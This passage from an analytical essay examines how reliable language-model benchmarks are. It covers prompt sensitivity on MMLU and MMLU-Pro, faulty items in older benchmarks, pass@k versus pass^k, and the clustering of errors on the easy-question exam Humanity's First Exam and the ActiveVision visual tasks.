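The 4 to 5 points of variation that Wang and colleagues found on MMLU may also be partly due to their choice of prompts. Polo and colleagues saw only small spreads in the overall MMLU score. They found no template that consistently worked best across models, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template they used.

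A direct test would take fairly little work, because the 6,810 questions that MMLU-Pro inherited from MMLU already exist with four options and with about ten. Running the same models and prompts on both versions, with the same answering and grading methods, would isolate the effect of the added options. Comparing these questions with the 5,886 that the filter removed, all with four options, would isolate the effect of difficulty. Both comparisons would require recording each answer and repeating some runs with the same prompt.

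### A better ranking, for as long as there is room

A stable total score is useful even if individual answers change with the prompt. People mostly use benchmarks to compare models, and a comparison fails if the choice of prompt affects scores more than the choice of model. On MMLU, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo were about 1 or 2 points apart, while the typical spread across prompts was 4 to 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, they were 9 points apart and the typical spread was 2. Wang and colleagues have a good case that MMLU-Pro ranked the models of 2024 more reliably.

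Even so, a ranking can depend on choices that people don't usually think of as part of the prompt. When Nalbandyan and colleagues rearranged the answer options, the gap between Llama-3.1 405B and Llama-3.1 70B ranged from 1 to 12 points, depending on where the correct answers were.

Errors that cancel across 12,032 items don't help a customer who asks a model one question with one prompt. For that customer, it matters whether the model would have given the same answer to a slightly different prompt, which the 24-prompt test didn't measure. This distinction still matters for newer models. When Zhang and colleagues added meaningless text, GPT-5.5's total on MMLU-Pro hardly changed, but the model did clearly worse on some of the questions.

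MMLU-Pro is also losing the headroom that made it useful. The best model of mid-2024 scored 72.6%. In late 2026, the tracking site LLM Reference lists 127 models on its *MMLU-Pro* page, and the one in 23rd place scores 86.7%. The next two score 86.4% and 86.3%. Some of these figures come from the developers' own tests, and differences in test settings may change scores by more than the 0.4 points separating these three models.

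GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, shortly before progress on that benchmark stalled. At that level, the prompt effect that lowers a model's score by 11 points at 72.6% lowers it by only about 7. Repeating the 24-prompt test on current models should therefore produce smaller spreads than a similar test would have in 2024, even if current models are just as sensitive to prompts as earlier ones.

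## Repeated success on easy questions and the last few per cent of errors

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up 15 older benchmarks to test whether the last few errors, such as those of a model that scores 95% on GSM8K, come from bad questions. People have mostly assumed that they do, called the benchmark saturated and moved on to a harder one. On most of the 15 benchmarks, faulty questions and answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' errors. The rest were real mistakes, some on very simple questions.

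A model may make a real mistake on a question every time or only once in 20 tries, and a single run of a benchmark can't show which. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models on easy questions repeatedly and in several versions. The best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but they got everything right in only 85.8% of the groups of related questions.

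### What was wrong with the old questions

Vendrow and colleagues took between 109 and 600 questions from each benchmark. Six of the benchmarks test maths, three test logic, three test reading comprehension, and the others cover tables, common sense and photographs. They gave every question to several leading models, then read each question that at least one model had got wrong. They corrected the answer key where only the key was wrong, and removed questions that contradicted themselves, left something out or had several reasonable answers. They call the results platinum benchmarks, meaning that a perfect score should be attainable.

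One maths problem mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer key says 2. A GSM8K problem gives the number of cattle stalls as ten and later as twenty. It asks how many cows are in eight of the stalls after 40 new cows arrive, and the answer is 192 with ten stalls but 176 with twenty. Another question asks whether a baby in a photograph is wearing socks, but the photograph doesn't show this.

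| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed | Key corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| MMLU high-school maths | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| Three reading tests together | 750 | 193 | 16 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| VQA v2.0 (questions about photographs) | 600 | 352 | all relabelled |

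According to the paper's introduction, 5% of GSM8K is faulty, but 27 faulty questions out of 300 is 9%. Leading models got only about 5% wrong, so they must often have given the expected answer to a faulty question. A model that scores 95% makes 15 errors in 300 questions, so even if all 15 were on faulty questions, it would have matched the key on the other 12. This is possible because a reader can often guess what a muddled question was meant to ask. Testers therefore can't calculate the highest attainable score by subtracting the share of faulty questions from 100%.

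Vendrow and colleagues point out that their counts are minimums, because they never looked at questions that every model answered as the key expected. The method may also make the models look better than they are. The researchers reviewed only questions that some model had failed, so removing a borderline question as ambiguous always removed a failure too. The same problem arose when a language model picked out the "truly irrelevant" details in the GSM-NoOp-style questions.

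### The mistakes that remained

One of the surviving questions, from Winograd, describes someone who can't find a spoon and stirs coffee with a pen. The person says this was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". The model has to decide whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Most of the models chose the pen, including OpenAI's o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

Some of the failures followed a pattern. When a question asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event over 85% of the time. Random guessing would be wrong only half the time, so these models had a consistent fault, though it would barely affect their scores on a benchmark with few such questions. These failures occurred on the original wording, so they aren't brittleness as defined here, but they show that a score considered saturated could hide a weakness.

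On most of the platinum benchmarks, no model got every question right. Vendrow and colleagues treat a perfect score as the sign that a model is reliable on a task. This is a demanding standard on the cleaned GSM8K, which has 274 questions. A model with a 1% chance of error on each question would get a perfect score only 6% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance would still fall short about a quarter of the time. But a model that gets all 274 right could plausibly have an error rate of up to about 1%, so one run can't distinguish a model that errs once in 1,000 answers from one that errs once in 200.

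### Two ways to count repeated tries

Testers who ask each question several times can report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, or pass^k, the chance that all k are. Kelly and colleagues credit pass^k to Yao and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024 with tau-bench, a benchmark for AI agents that deal with customers. Pass@k suits work where someone can check the answers and keep a correct one, such as writing a program that can be tested, while pass^k suits work where nobody checks and each wrong answer does harm.

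If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

| Chance of a right answer | Pass@4 | Pass^4 | Pass^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 66% | 19% |
| 97% | over 99.9% | 89% | 61% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 96% | 85% |

Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate both measures from a limited number of attempts. If a model gets c of n attempts right, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no error:

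pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a model gets five of six attempts right. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of them contain only right answers, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Pass@4 is 100%, since any four attempts include at least three right ones.

The formulas apply to one question at a time, and a benchmark's pass^k is the average over its questions. This average depends on how the errors are distributed. If a model scores 97% because every question has a 3% chance of going wrong, its pass^4 is 89%. If it scores 97% because it always fails three questions in 100 and never fails the others, its pass^4 is still 97%. A saturated score is compatible with either case. The difference matters to customers because they might learn to avoid the kinds of question the second model fails, whereas the first model could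 fail on any question.

If a model fails a question on every try, the answer key may be wrong or the model may be unable to answer the question. Repeated tries can't show which, so someone still has to read the questions that always fail, as Vendrow and colleagues did.

### An exam made of easy questions

Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 20 categories, such as counting objects, simple arithmetic, following formatting rules and everyday physics. One prompt shows several mugs of coffee, and the model has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word.

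The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question, called a seed, and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from leading developers, without web search or code. They keep 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try, GPT-6.2 Sol 97.3% and Gemini 4 Neon 96.8%. Scores on the main measure, family pass^4, were 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 80.5% for Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

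The top five models were within about 2 points of each other on a single try but spread over 12 points on family pass^4, so the stricter measure restores some of the headroom lost on the easy questions. The uncertainty also grows, and with 136 families, GPT-6.2 Astra's score has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

### Sixteen answers, not four

The name "family pass^4" suggests four answers, perhaps one for each prompt in a family. If so, the results look like ordinary errors adding up. A model that is right 97% of the time would get all four independent answers right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴), close to the top five's average of 85.8%.

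But the measure combines repeated tries with variants. According to Faisal, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly in all four attempts, 16 answers in total. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) also refers to 16 right answers in a row. If the 16 answers were independent, the prediction would fall to 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, and the top models did far better than that.

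Their errors must therefore be concentrated in a minority of families. The table shows how much this matters for a model that gets 3% of its answers wrong.

| Where the errors fall | Families with all 16 right |
|---|---|
| Every answer has the same 3% chance of being wrong | 61% |
| 3% of prompts always fail, scattered among the families | 89% |
| 3% of families always fail | 97% |

The actual 85.8% is close to the middle row, but other mixtures would also produce it. For example, a model could fail half the time on twice as many prompts, with those prompts partly clustered in the same families.

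GPT-6.2 Astra's figures allow a more exact calculation. An error rate of 2.2% means an average of 0.35 wrong answers per family of 16. Only 7.6% of families had any wrong answers, so the average number in those families was

0.35 / 0.076 = 4.6

If its errors were independent, the model would have given at least one wrong answer in 30% of the 136 families, averaging about 1.2 wrong answers in each of those. Instead, it gave wrong answers in about ten families, and more than a quarter of its answers in those families were wrong.

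Kelly and colleagues write that high single-try accuracy masks substantial reliability deficits. This is true in that few readers would guess from a score of 97% that a model makes at least one error in one question family out of seven. But the leading models were right every time on the great majority of families, far more than their single-try scores would predict if errors were spread evenly over all the questions.

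A few wrong answer keys could explain part of the remaining loss. Each family has four prompts, and one wrong key among them makes the family impossible to pass. If 1% of the 544 prompts had wrong keys, each in a different family, no model could score above about 96%. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, which makes wrong keys unlikely for the seeds, but the variants would need the same check.

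### Inconsistency and lucky guesses

Kelly and colleagues also report family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. The top five models all scored 100%. The researchers subtract family pass^4 from this figure to get the Family Reliability Gap, which ranged from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for the worst model. They present it as the difference between what a model can do and what it does every time.

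The size of the gap depends partly on the number of attempts per prompt. Any model that sometimes fails would show a larger gap with eight attempts than with four, and a smaller one with two. The gap is useful for comparing models that took the same test, but a gap of 7.6 points has no meaning by itself.

A perfect family pass@4 also does not necessarily show that a model has the ability it needs. A score of 100% may mean that the model answered each of the four prompts in every family correctly at least once. But if one right answer anywhere in the family is enough, a model could fail the same prompt on every attempt and still score 100%. This looser rule seems more likely, because the model that got all 16 answers right in only 18.6% of families still scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4.

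Even under the stricter rule, luck could account for some of the successes. A model that can't tell whether a picture contains seven blocks or eight, and picks one at random, will be right at least once in four tries 94% of the time. Its mixed results make it look like a model that can count the blocks but does so unreliably. Pass@k is least trustworthy on questions with few plausible answers, which include many easy questions. Asking for a long answer, such as the five colours on the neon sign, leaves much less room for luck.

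The family score also doesn't distinguish brittleness from unsteadiness. A model that always gets the seed right and always fails one of its variants is brittle, provided the variant is no harder. A model that gets each of the four prompts right on three attempts out of four is unsteady, but changing the question makes no difference to it. Both fail the family. To tell them apart, testers can compute pass^4 for single prompts and compare it with the family score. If a model's pass^4 is nearly as high as its single-try score, it fails consistently on particular prompts. Testers can then check whether it also fails the other prompts in the same families.

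### Questions chosen because models failed them

Kelly and colleagues started with embarrassing mistakes that people had shared on social media, rather than drawing questions at random from everyday life. They worked out which abilities were involved and wrote new seed questions for each ability. They then tried every question four times on each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong and reviewers agreed that the question was simple, that anyone could relate to it and that a failure would be shocking.

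This filter is sensible for an exam that sets out to find weak spots, since questions that every model always gets right would reveal nothing. But it makes errors much more common on the exam than in ordinary use. If each answer to a question has an error rate e, the question passes the filter with probability

1 − (1 − e)²⁰

The chance of passing the filter is 64% for a question that models get wrong one time in 20, but only 2% for one that they get wrong one time in 1,000. Suppose that 5% of everyday questions are of the first kind and 95% are of the second. The average error rate is then about 0.35% in everyday use and 3.2%, about nine times as high, among the questions that pass the filter. The real proportions are unknown, but the exam's 2% to 4% error rates for the best models can't be used to estimate how often those models fail at simple tasks.

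The effect on the newest models is harder to judge because none of the top three was on the panel. They may no longer make some of the errors that kept questions in the exam, but questions that models got wrong in the spring of 2026 are probably still harder than average for their successors.

The same caution applies to claims about long tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. At 97% accuracy per step, a task becomes more likely to fail than succeed at 23 steps. This calculation assumes that every step is as error-prone as an exam question, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. The exam's results contradict the second assumption. The model could work for much longer without a mistake on steps it handles well,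 but might fail at the first step of a task that depends on one of its weak spots.

The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, several points below the best models, even though the selection favoured people by keeping only seeds that most raters got right. Asking a person the same question four times would test memory more than reliability, but a person could answer each of the four prompts in a family once. If people's errors were independent, a 90.8% success rate would give four right answers in only 68% of families. Human errors probably cluster as well, so the true figure would be higher. Without that figure, the exam shows that models make mistakes on questions most people can answer, but not that they are less consistent than people.

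### Mistakes about pictures

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas attributes 31% to misjudged positions, directions or paths, and 23% to miscounted objects. Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 prompts (58%), which partly explains the high share of visual errors. But the error rate was still at least twice as high on prompts with pictures as on text-only prompts.

If the 73% pools the wrong answers of all 18 models, most of them came from the weaker models, and the best models' errors may have a different mix. But Kelly and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped far less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols. This makes sense if the model misreads the picture at the start, because reasoning for longer won't correct a wrong count of mugs.

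### Tasks that models fail nearly every time

In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested models of mid-2026 on visual tasks they could hardly do. The tasks in their benchmark, ActiveVision, include tracing a tangled rope from end to end, counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, and finding every piece of fabric with the same outline as a template. A person solves these by looking back at the picture repeatedly. The researchers made the shapes and positions too irregular to describe briefly, so a model can't summarise the picture once in words and work from the summary.

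There are 17 tasks with five items each. For each item, a program draws a diagram with a known answer, and an image generator turns it into something like a photograph. GPT-5.5 scored highest among the models, with nine of the 85 items right, or 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 got three right. Three people, working alone and with no time limit set by the testers, scored 97.6%, 96.5% and 94.1%, an average of 96.1%.

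The human scores also help check the answer key. The image generator could have merged two patches of grass or left out a strand of rope, which would make the stored answer wrong. But people who had never seen the key agreed with it about 96% of the time, so such mistakes can't explain much of the models' failure.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. But each task had only five items, and a model with a 10.6% chance of answering each item correctly would, on average, score zero on about ten tasks. The results show that GPT-5.5 was very weak across the benchmark, but not that some tasks were impossible for it while others were within reach.

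Models have meanwhile come close to saturating popular visual benchmarks such as MMMU-Pro. Their difficulty with tracing a rope doesn't make them brittle, because rope tracing is a separate ability that those benchmarks hardly tested, rather than a reworded question about a chart. The high scores are accurate for the abilities tested but shouldn't be read as scores for vision in general.

Whether a model fails a question occasionally or consistently affects how its errors can be fixed. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, and its attempts are independent, taking the most common of five answers raises its accuracy to at least 99%. If the chance is 10.6%, a majority of the five will be right only about 1% of the time. Voting would also do little to improve GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy on any prompt in Humanity's First Exam that it fails on most attempts.

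More reasoning barely helped on ActiveVision, but tools helped more. Coding agents built on these models scored between 24.7% and 50.6% when they could write and run their own image-analysis programs. The gains came mainly on tasks that a program can solve reliably. Following a path remained difficult, and on realistic images the agents often missed their programs' errors because spotting them required looking carefully at the picture.
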